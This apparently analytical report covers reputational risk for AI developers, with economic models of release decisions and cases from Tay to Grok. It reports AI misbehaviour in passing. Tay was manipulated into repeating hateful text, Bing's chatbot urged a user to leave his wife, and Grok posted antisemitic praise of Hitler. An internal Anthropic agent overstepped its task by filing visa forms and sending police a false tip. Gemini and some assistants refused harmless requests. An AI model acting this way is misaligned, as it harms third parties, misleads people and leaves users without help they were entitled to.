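# Reputational risk in releasing widely used AI models: how organisations assess and manage it

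## What reputational risk means for a company that releases AI models

An organisation's reputation is what its customers, staff, investors, regulators and the public believe about it and expect of it. Reputational risk is the chance that these beliefs worsen and the organisation loses something as a result, such as sales, employees or the goodwill of a legislature. A company that releases AI models faces an unusual form of this risk because its product generates new text, images or code for each user, and no employee checks the output first. Releasing a model means making it available outside the organisation, whether to a few partners or to anyone who wants to download it.

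This definition treats reputation as what other people think of a company. Eccles, Newquist and Schatz (2007) did the same in *Reputation and Its Risks*, a Harvard Business Review article, and distinguished reputation from a company's real character, which may be better or worse. They added that a company has separate reputations with investors and employees, and may have a good reputation for its products but a poor one for its environmental record. All three ran firms that sold advice or media analysis on reputation, so they may overstate the urgency of the problem. They still give a useful account of where the risk comes from: a gap between reputation and reality, changing expectations, and poor coordination inside the company.

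BP is one example of a company whose reputation was better than its performance. The oil company had advertised itself as environmentally responsible under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and in 2003 and 2004 favourable stories about it in leading British, German and US media outnumbered unfavourable ones by about two to one. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a year later oil leaked from a corroded pipeline in Alaska. By 2006 unfavourable stories outnumbered favourable ones. A company's reputation can also be worse than its performance. American carmakers had almost caught up with Japanese quality by 2001, but buyers remained sceptical.

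What people expect of a company can change even when its conduct does not. GlaxoSmithKline's shareholders at first backed its lawsuit against the South African government over cheap generic AIDS drugs, but turned against it in 2001 after campaigners and the trial made the company look greedy. In *Reconceptualizing and managing reputation risk in the knowledge economy*, Scott and Walsham (2005) criticise definitions of reputation risk because they tend to be static and to treat reputation as an asset. Such definitions fit poorly with the shareholders' change of mind.

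An example of poor coordination from the software industry applies almost directly to AI companies. A marketing department launches a large campaign before the developers have found and fixed the bugs, and the company must then either sell a flawed product or miss its release date. In 2005 the Economist Intelligence Unit asked 269 executives who at their companies had major responsibility for reputational risk, and 84 percent named the chief executive. Eccles and colleagues took this to mean that nobody was doing the daily work of coordination.

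### From an output to a loss

Suppose a company releases a chat assistant built on a general-purpose language model, one that accepts any request in words instead of performing a single fixed task. A landlord types in the name of a prospective tenant, a schoolteacher, and asks about her past. The answer includes a conviction for theft in 2019 that does not exist. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods like this.

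The landlord turns the teacher away. She has suffered third-party harm, meaning harm to someone who is neither a customer of the company nor an investor in it. The company has so far lost nothing, and its customer, the landlord, may be satisfied. Then the teacher learns the reason and posts a picture of the answer, and a newspaper runs the story. Readers may blame the landlord for not checking the answer, or the company for making the model. If they blame the company, subscribers may cancel, a school district may drop its contract, an engineer may take a job elsewhere, and a friendly legislator may become less supportive.

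This chain of events can stop at any step. The landlord may distrust the answer, the teacher may never hear of it, or the newspaper may choose to run other stories. Each step has a probability that depends on the steps before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that this one answer harms the company. That chance is very small, but the chance that at least one of very many answers harms the company may not be.

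US bank supervisors long used a similar definition. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) restates the Fed's 1995 wording, under which negative publicity, "whether true or not", can lead to lost customers, costly litigation or lower revenue. The phrase "whether true or not" matters for AI companies because a forged image of an answer their model never produced could do the same damage as a real one.

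Blame is the hardest part of reputational risk to predict. The open-source foundation FINOS says in *Reputational Risk*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, that people see an AI system as an extension of the firm's values, culture and governance, not as a separate tool. FINOS has in mind a bank that offers its customers a chatbot. But a model developer often reaches the public through another company's product, and the public may blame either company or both. Specialists also disagree about who is responsible. Solaiman (2023) reported in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that only about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should bear responsibility for what others do with a publicly released system.

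### Why general models are unusual

Every user gets answers from the same model, so one flaw can affect many people. FINOS says a flaw in a traditional system might affect one customer or one transaction, while a flaw in an AI system can reach thousands of customers at once. It also says the effect on reputation grows exponentially, but offers no data for this. If the teacher's invented conviction came from a general weakness in how the model handles common names, the model has invented convictions for other people too, and a journalist can find them by typing in names for an afternoon.

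The developer also cannot list the uses beforehand. Solaiman, who wrote the paper at the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, observed that people were still discovering new uses and misuses of these systems. Perhaps nobody at the company in the example thought of tenant screening, and so nobody tested for it.

Screenshots of a chat assistant's answers also create reputational risk. The answers are short and make sense on their own, so they are easy to capture, but a screenshot usually leaves out the earlier messages, the warning at the foot of the page and the number of attempts the user needed. Someone who sees it cannot tell whether the answer is typical or one that a determined user got on the fiftieth try.

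Groups with opposed values also judge the same output. Solaiman pointed out that religion, culture and personal belief shape what people regard as appropriate, and gave the example of sexual content, which is acceptable to generate in some cultures and legally restricted in others. If a parent asks the assistant whether a schoolteacher should discuss her faith in class, a yes will anger some people, a no will anger others, and a refusal to answer may annoy both. A model's audiences can clash over a single picture within a day, whereas GlaxoSmithKline's investors and critics took some years to clash.

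Finally, many models now work as agents, using tools such as e-mail, web browsers and payment accounts to carry out tasks. If the landlord had handed the whole job to an agent, it might have rejected the application and written to the other landlords in the building before anyone read its output. A sceptical person reading a chat answer still has a chance to stop the harm, but an agent can remove that chance by acting first. The people it affects may never have used the system or agreed to deal with it.

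### Release options and what a company can take back

A company's ability to respond to a bad output depends on how it released the model. Solaiman ordered the release options into six levels, using systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

At the closed end of the scale, nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. Staged release is next. The developer widens access gradually and checks for trouble at each stage, as OpenAI did when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. With hosted access, people use a website or app to reach a model running on the company's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney. Access through an application programming interface (API), which is how OpenAI first offered GPT-3, lets other companies' software send requests to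 the model. A downloadable release provides the weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A fully open release adds the other components, including the training data and documentation. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a timetable, and each stage is itself hosted, downloadable or something else.

While a company keeps the model on its own servers, it can revoke a user's access, cap the number of requests, add a filter, or replace the released version with an earlier one (a rollback). The developer in the example could block answers about private people's criminal records that same afternoon, but it could not undo the landlord's decision or recall the picture.

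A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. Users can copy them and disable the content filters, and the developer cannot reliably track what happens next, so the teacher's conviction could keep appearing in products the company does not know about. Restricting downloads to approved people helps only somewhat, since they can pass the files on. A staged release can also fail before its final stage. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

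Closed release is not clearly better for a company's reputation. Solaiman noted that open systems make outside audits and research easier. An outsider who finds the weakness with names early may spare the company worse publicity later. Keeping control of a model may also attract blame, because a company that could have switched off a feature but left it running for a month has fewer excuses than one whose model somebody else altered.

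### Harm and embarrassment

The teacher's case combines two things that often come apart: an output can harm someone, and it can become public.

| | The public sees it | The public does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A newspaper prints the false conviction that cost the teacher a flat | The landlord turns the teacher away and never tells her why |
| **Not harmful** | The assistant miscounts the letters in a short word, and the picture spreads as a joke | The assistant misspells the teacher's name in a draft, and the landlord corrects it |

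The left-hand column of the table contains the failures that carry reputational risk, and the top row contains those that cause harm, so only one cell has both. A company that cared only about its reputation would work on the letter-counting errors and ignore the silent rejections, however many there were. Concern about reputation can make a company careful only about harms it expects people to discover.

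Outputs can move between cells. A lawsuit, a researcher or a reporter can reveal hundreds of hidden rejections at once, and until then those rejections widen the gap between what people believe about the company and what is true. Eccles and colleagues were confident that such gaps eventually come to light. That is plausible for a refinery explosion, but much less certain when a teacher never learns that an assistant had any part in her failed application. The boundaries between rows are also unclear because harm has no agreed definition, and people who accept that losing a flat is a harm may disagree about a demeaning stereotype.

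### Whether the idea is too vague to manage

Some people who have tried to manage reputational risk concluded that nobody can do it objectively. The strongest evidence comes from US bank supervision. From the mid-1990s the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined banks for "reputation risk" alongside risks such as bad loans and shortage of cash. The OCC announced in March 2025 that it would stop, and the Federal Reserve (2025) followed on 23 June. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then made the change binding with a final rule that bars both agencies from criticising or penalising a bank on the basis of reputation risk. The rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in April and took effect on 9 June. That same month the supervisors removed the term from some of their shared documents, according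 to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026 but does not appear to have finalised it by early December.

In *Statement on Reputation Risk Proposal*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called reputation risk a "vague and inherently subjective standard" that drew attention away from measurable financial risks. The OCC and FDIC argued in the Federal Register that their examiners could not predict how the public would react to a bank's decisions, could not tell banks how to measure the risk, and sometimes relied on their own opinions of a customer's politics or line of business. The OCC also reviewed its own records and found that its reputation ratings did not help forecast which banks would fail once the analysis accounted for the standard ratings of a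 bank's financial health and management.

The forecasting result is weaker than it looks, because the rule's definition of reputation risk excludes bad publicity "clearly and directly related to the financial or operational condition" of a bank. When critics of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, the agencies replied that the public had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which did not count as reputation risk. With these costly cases excluded, the remaining bad publicity unsurprisingly does little to predict failure. Failure is also an extreme outcome, and an AI company can lose customers and engineers for years without going bankrupt.

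The agencies also answer much of this objection. Their rule restrains examiners but leaves banks free to decide whom to serve. A company that watches its own customers is in a different position from an official who guesses at public opinion on a firm's behalf and has the power to punish it. The agencies add that most damage to a bank's reputation reaches the bank through credit, market or operational risk, which they can assess directly. An AI developer can likewise track specific causes and effects of reputational damage, by measuring how often its model invents criminal records for real people and by counting complaints, cancelled subscriptions and hostile news stories. Eccles and colleagues even gave a numerical standard for a good reputation, with at least 20 percent of stories in leading media positive and no more than 10 percent negative, though those thresholds came from the media-analysis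 institute that Schatz founded.

Part of the objection still holds. The agencies note in a footnote that banks, too, had been unable to explain how to measure reputation risk in their own programmes. In October 2026 the OCC faulted the nine largest national banks for broad reputation policies without clear standards, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Banking experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the report and called reputation risk very real. But the complaint about missing standards would also apply to an AI company, especially where people with opposed values judge the same answer. Testers can count the convictions a model invents, but they have a much harder time estimating how many people an answer about abortion will anger, or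 which people. A team that blocks a launch over "reputation" on such a question should be able to name the outputs, the people who would object and the loss it expects, because otherwise it may be presenting its own opinions as the public's.

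## When fear for its reputation makes a company careful, in theory

Even if a company can't predict how many people an answer will anger, it may be able to compare the money it would save by being careless with the money it would lose from a bad reputation. Economists have built a theory on that comparison. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why a seller would keep a promise that no court could enforce. They were concerned with qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. The reliability of a chat assistant is also hard to measure.

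In their model a firm promises high quality, which buyers cannot check before they pay. The firm can keep its promise and sell again next period. Or it can deliver the cheapest product that passes a quick inspection, charge the full price once, and lose every customer who wanted the better product. Its managers care only about money. They keep the promise when

π / r > G / (1 + r)

Here π is the profit the firm makes each period from honest sales, beyond what it could earn elsewhere, G is its profit in the one period when it cheats, and r is the interest rate. The left side is today's value of an endless run of honest profits, and the right side is today's value of the profit from one period of cheating. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the firm stays honest as long as a period of cheating earns less than 21 times the profit of an honest period.

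This condition can hold only if π, the extra profit an honest firm earns, is above zero. In a perfectly competitive market the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing extra and has nothing to lose. It will cheat even if every customer hears about it the next day. Buyers who want quality must therefore pay more than the product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler likened this premium to "protection money". The premium attracts new firms, which compete for it by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, a sign or an advertising campaign. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Buyers can see from an expensive campaign how much the seller has at stake, even though they may learn nothing from it about the product.

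The argument holds only if buyers notice failures, blame the right firm and can leave. Each of these conditions is doubtful for AI models. The landlord who was told of a false conviction did not notice the error. Klein and Leffler allowed for this, arguing that cheating becomes more profitable and the premium has to rise when buyers share information imperfectly, forget, or are continually joined by uninformed newcomers. Leaving is easy for someone with a monthly subscription and much harder for a company that has built its software around one developer's model. The teacher cannot leave because she never bought anything, so harm to third parties like her affects the calculation only if customers, staff or legislators care about it.

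Blame may be the weakest of the three. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic model of one AI provider and the firms that build products on its model, assumes that the provider suffers no direct reputational loss and no liability when something goes wrong. The reason given is that the provider does not fully control how those firms further train and deploy the model, so responsibility is hard to assign. The provider in the paper can still have a reason to invest in safety, because the firms bear the costs of accidents and may pay for a safer product. The assumption of no direct loss does not fit an assistant that carries its provider's own name, but it does describe a market in which Klein and Leffler's mechanism would reach the provider only through its business customers.

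### A release decision in numbers

In Klein and Leffler's account, a firm that cheats is certain to lose its customers, but a company that releases an AI model too early may keep them, because the failure may never happen.

Suppose that releasing a model gains a company 100. If it releases now, the chance of a visible failure is 2 percent. Longer testing would cut that to 0.5 percent, but the delay would cost 30. A failure would cost an established company, the incumbent, 3,000 in future business and a newcomer 300. It would also cost the public 5,000.

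| | Release now | Delay, then release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 − 2% × 3,000 = 40 | 70 − 0.5% × 3,000 = 55 | Delay |
| Newcomer | 100 − 2% × 300 = 94 | 70 − 0.5% × 300 = 68.5 | Release now |
| Society | 100 − 2% × 5,000 = 0 | 70 − 0.5% × 5,000 = 45 | Delay |

The bottom row leaves out the company's own reputational loss because much of the business it loses would go to its competitors. Society would be better off if both companies waited. The newcomer releases its model anyway, even if it is just as decent as the incumbent.

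Delay costs the company 30 and lowers the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than 2,000 (1.5 percent of 2,000 is 30), about 67 times the cost of the delay. When failures are rare, a company must have a very large amount to lose before reputation alone will make it spend even modest sums on care. Measurements of actual reputational penalties show whether companies have that much to lose.

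The incumbent would also stop being cautious if delay became too expensive. Waiting reduces its expected losses by 45, so if a rival were about to take its customers and the delay cost 50 instead of 30, it would release at once.

The newcomer's 300 may also be too low. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm whose customers expect it to grow has more future profit to lose, and so needs a smaller premium to stay honest. A start-up that hopes to become the next incumbent might already act like one. They also noted that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium will keep it honest in its last period. Buyers foresee this and stop paying for quality in that period, so the firm has no reason to stay honest in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this collapse, but a start-up with two months'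 cash left still has little reason to protect a name it may not need.

### A reputation shared by an industry

The argument so far has treated each company's reputation as its own, but the public may not distinguish so carefully between AI developers. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper published in a journal in 1996, Tirole explained how a group acquires a reputation. Outsiders have only patchy information about each member's past, so they also rely on the group's record. They would ignore that record if they could see every member's conduct perfectly, and no member would gain by behaving well if outsiders could see none of it.

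A group's bad reputation can last. In Tirole's model of corruption, a single period in which cheating becomes unusually profitable can make a group permanently corrupt. Members who cheated have already damaged their records, so they gain little by reforming. New members are distrusted because of what earlier members did, so they find that honesty isn't worthwhile and cheat too. A one-period crackdown does not undo this.

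Tirole wrote about officials, traders and workers within a firm. In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries and called the result a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture that many farmers share and nobody owns. Barnett and King write in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that such a commons exists when one firm's actions change how people judge its rivals. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the first chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety body said of its members, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

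Shared danger can make companies less careful, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose five identical companies face the same choice as before. Any failure still costs 3,000 in lost business, but the loss now falls equally on all five, at 600 each. If all of them delay, each expects 55, and if all of them release now, each expects 40, so they would do better to wait together. But a company that releases while the other four wait benefits from their care and expects 76, while one that waits as the others release expects only 19. Each company therefore does better by releasing now, whatever its rivals do, and all five end up with 40.

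Industries have tried to protect their shared reputation by regulating themselves. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and some years later the US chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King examined how 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. An average accident lowered the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, by about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and by almost nothing afterwards.

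The programme therefore seems to have protected the shared reputation, but it may not have made the companies much more careful. Earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suspect that the programme protected the reputation through information, since members held thousands of plant tours, briefed local officials and helped each other respond after an accident. Some of this information may have corrected exaggerated fear, because after Bhopal even minor spills made front pages. Members also got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did, so a company could benefit from the programme without joining.

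An industry code for AI developers might calm legislators without making any model safer. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists impartial evaluation among the requirements for a self-regulation programme, and notes that third parties often check compliance in the more successful ones.

### Who gets the model first

Besides deciding whether to release a model, a company can choose who receives it first. For a model that finds security flaws in software, this may matter more than the date of the public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between an AI lab, a defender who maintains software and an adversary who attacks it. The lab moves first, deciding how many rounds the defender will have the new model before the adversary gets it. A head start of zero is a public release. The lab can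 also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both.

The defender and the adversary then race. The adversary has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait while users install it. Each attempt at finding, writing or testing succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also compare it with the old software to work out what the flaw was. The game has a fixed number of rounds and the adversary's gain is the defender's loss, so Landolt and colleagues can solve it by working backwards from the final round. They then find the head start that maximises the lab's payoff:

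lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds of delay)

Some of the numbers in the game come from real data. Each round is a week, and a shipped patch takes nine rounds to reach all users because software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. The success probabilities have much weaker support. Landolt and colleagues had five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, estimate them from benchmark results and documents published by the models' developers. The personas all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and rated five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Their estimates of the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 14 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the second most advanced model, to 26 percent for Mythos Preview, but the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24 to 31 percent.

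The main finding is that the defender benefits from having a better model than the adversary, but hardly at all from a better model that both have. When both use the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit of welfare equals the damage a single exploit does in a round when no user has the patch.) If the defender has Mythos Preview and the adversary still uses Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. A shared upgrade helps the defender little because the defender has more steps to complete than the adversary, and a better model doesn't make users install patches sooner. An adversary that is ready earlier also has more weeks to do damage.

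Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release. For that release, the best head start in the game is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when there are two flaws to fix, and 12 rounds when there is one. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a lab, so they picked a value from the range in which the choice is not trivial, and they warn against reading the window as a precise duration. The preference for some head start is more robust, and held in 80 to 95 percent of runs when they varied the panel's estimates. However, the panel's five personas were built on one model and could easily share an error that such a test would miss.

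The game models public welfare, not reputation. Landolt and colleagues chose to count the defender's losses in full in the lab's payoff, but included no term for lost customers or hostile headlines. A lab that cared only about its reputation might like a programme such as Glasswing for the favourable press. It might also prefer an embargo, because nobody can blame an attack on a model that nobody outside the lab has, even though an embargo gives the defender no lead in the game.

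### Discipline, excess caution and brand protection

Supporters of reputational pressure can point to things it does better than other controls. A company can respond to a critical headline the same afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Customers can leave over a fault that no plaintiff could prove in court, such as an assistant's habit of flattering its users. Campaigners can make a company consider people who are not its customers. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014), a theoretical study of activist campaigns, concludes that a campaign typically makes society better off when the firm cares intensely about its reputation, the activist is not too zealous, and the harm to outsiders is serious. The incumbent in the example fits that description well.

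The main weakness of the argument that fear for its reputation makes a company careful is that the pressure is weakest on newcomers, which have the least reputation to lose. A newcomer with a small hosted service has fewer users, so its failures do less damage. But having few users doesn't limit the damage if a small company publishes the weights of a capable model, because anyone can then copy them.

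Other critics worry that reputational pressure makes companies too careful. People rarely tell a newspaper that a model helped them, but one terrible answer may reach millions of readers. Suppose the incumbent's delay also deprives users of help worth 60 to them. Society then loses 90 from the delay, more than the 75 of expected harm it prevents, so the company should release. It waits because it counts only its own loss of 30. Refusals raise the same problem on a small scale. If someone asks whether two common medicines are safe together, a refusal does the company almost no harm, while a wrong answer could do it a great deal. The company may therefore train the assistant to refuse such questions even when it would nearly always be right, which leaves the person without an answer.

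Competition limits excessive refusals, since users notice them and will leave for an assistant that refuses less. But I would not rely on competition when rivals fear the same headlines and refuse the same questions. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, campaigns that only shift benefits from one group to another always reduce welfare. Disputes over values often resemble such campaigns, because a company that removes an answer to placate one audience takes it away from another.

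The third complaint is that a company worried about its reputation will protect its brand and neglect harms nobody sees. The incumbent's figures support this. If the public learns of only one failure in ten, the incumbent's expected loss from a failure drops from 3,000 to 300, and it makes the same choice as the newcomer, even though the harm is unchanged. It may also find it cheaper to prepare for blame than to prevent failures. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun to plan for the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. Such planning is sensible and compatible with working hard on prevention, but it does not itself make a catastrophe less likely.

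The usual reply is that hidden harms come out eventually, and that people judge a cover-up more harshly than the original failure. A case Kahn describes gives this some support. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the tip went to a spam folder, so no one outside the company had noticed. Anthropic apparently found the incidents months later while reviewing its logs.

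The same case shows a problem with the reply, because Anthropic drew bad publicity by searching its logs, and a company that searched less would have avoided it. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to immediately disclose any such incidents they knew of. This kind of order makes concealment harder, but a company can still comply without looking for incidents, since it has to disclose only those it knows about.

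### What liability would add

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, would let the teacher claim compensation even if she were not a customer and no newspaper took an interest. The amount would depend on her loss, not on the value of the company's brand. In the example, the newcomer would wait if it expected to pay more than 1,700 of the 5,000 that a failure costs the public. If it expected to pay the full 5,000, releasing now would be worth −6 and waiting would be worth 43.5.

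Members of the US Congress made several AI liability proposals in the autumn of 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties bring lawsuits against AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

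Kahn found growing support for strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not negligent and meant no harm, just as a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it injures. He also warned that strict liability might not work, and that it could limit open-source development or push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The worry about open source makes sense because a developer that gives its weights away earns little from each user and cannot withdraw the model after the first accident.

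Liability also shares some of reputation's defects. A newcomer worth 1,000 in total cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards, and only a potential loss of 2,000 would make it wait. The teacher cannot sue if she never learns why the landlord turned her away. And where reputation already makes a company too cautious, liability can make it more so. In the case where delay deprives users of 60, full liability would raise the amount the incumbent saves by waiting from 45 to 120, even though society would still be better off with the release.

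A rule that applies before any failure avoids the first two of these problems. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An official could demand this proof even from a company with no money and no visible accidents. But the official would need to know which steps are reasonable, and bank examiners' attempts to judge reputation risk show how quickly such a standard can turn into personal opinion.

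Klein and Leffler deliberately left the law out of their model, but they pointed out that even a written guarantee costs money to specify and enforce, so the fear of losing customers may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". This suggests that courts are least likely to replace reputation where a guarantee is hardest to specify and enforce. A court can examine a falsely reported conviction that loses someone a flat much more easily than an assistant's habit of being slightly too agreeable to everyone, every day.

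## Released models that damaged their makers' reputations

In theory, a company takes care when a visible failure would cost it enough business. Reporters and companies have left a good record of why some well-known models failed and how fast their makers reacted, but there is much less evidence of what those failures cost.

### Tay, Galactica and Bing

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was soon posting tweets that denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

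Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. According to PCWorld, he admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers thought users had typed "repeat after me" followed by something vile, and that Tay had repeated the phrase and learned it.

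Microsoft had tested Tay before the launch. Lee, quoted by Neowin, described filters, user studies with varied groups, and stress tests meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". The company also had experience with an earlier chatbot that had 40 million users. But user studies may not show what happens when a crowd on Twitter wants to break the product, because most volunteers want it to work.

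In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science trained on some 48 million papers and other texts, with a public demonstration meant to summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Even without an attack, the model invented references and wrote a fluent history of bears in space. Scientists posted the results, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, although the weights remained available. About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts but was very popular with the public. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, whereas OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as something to try out. Galactica therefore fell further short of what people expected, though ChatGPT was also more versatile.

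Microsoft had another failure in February 2023, when it gave its Bing search engine a chatbot based on an OpenAI model. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it treated some other users as threats. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which also tended to copy the user's tone. Ten days after the launch, the company limited each conversation to five turns, but it began to relax the limit within days.

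Bing does not seem to have lost users. In March 2023 Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time. The chatbot's strange conversations may have attracted some of them. Bing was also a distant second to Google, so it had few satisfied customers to lose.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, a year after a factual error in a demonstration of Gemini's predecessor, Bard, had embarrassed the company. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused all images of people on 22 February, the same week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

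The next day Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an explanation by one of its senior vice presidents (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, he wrote, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

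Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people to correct an earlier embarrassment, but the change caused two more. Google had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini also became much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The first fault is easy to miss in testing. A tester might write 500 requests that leave ethnicity open, such as "a doctor" or "a family at dinner", and check whether the pictures vary. Gemini could pass all 500 and still fail on every request for a German soldier in 1943. To catch the fault, the tester has to expect the correction to go too far and include requests for which variety is wrong.

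Raghavan's explanation is fairly believable because he blamed Google's own choices rather than its users. But he did not describe the tuning, which could mean further training of the model or hidden rewriting of users' requests. He also did not explain why nobody at Google had tested a request for a picture of a Viking before the launch or, if somebody had, why the company launched anyway.

The refusals also hurt Google's reputation, which its excess caution was meant to protect. The theory that a company loses almost nothing when its model declines to answer may hold for a question about two medicines, where only the person asking notices. But when refusals seem to follow a political pattern, people can test the model themselves and post the results.

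Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Gemini generated images of people again, but would not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results. Google began to restore the feature in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. Its clearest loss was about six months without a feature it had considered ready.

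### Grok's posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its chatbot Grok into the social network X, where it answers users in public. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok from replying in text that evening. A Turkish court blocked some of its output the next day.

xAI published an explanation on 12 July. It blamed a change to the software that passes instructions to the bot, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The change had revived some old instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok matched the tone by adding more extremism. xAI found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions,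 and reported that the faulty version had run for 16 hours.

This account fits the posts, but it may be incomplete. Days earlier, xAI had openly added a similar instruction that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. xAI removed that line after the scandal. Musk had also publicly complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media. If the new line contributed, xAI overcorrected in the opposite political direction from Google with Gemini.

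xAI had also had a warning. In May 2025 Grok had inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later another change to the instructions caused trouble for most of a day.

The commercial effects were mixed. On 14 July, six days after the posts in which xAI's model praised Hitler, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI developers. Buyers that want several suppliers can be willing to overlook such an incident. Another agency, which buys software for the whole federal government, reportedly dropped xAI from a planned deal that summer, but signed one in September.

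### Grok's pictures of real people

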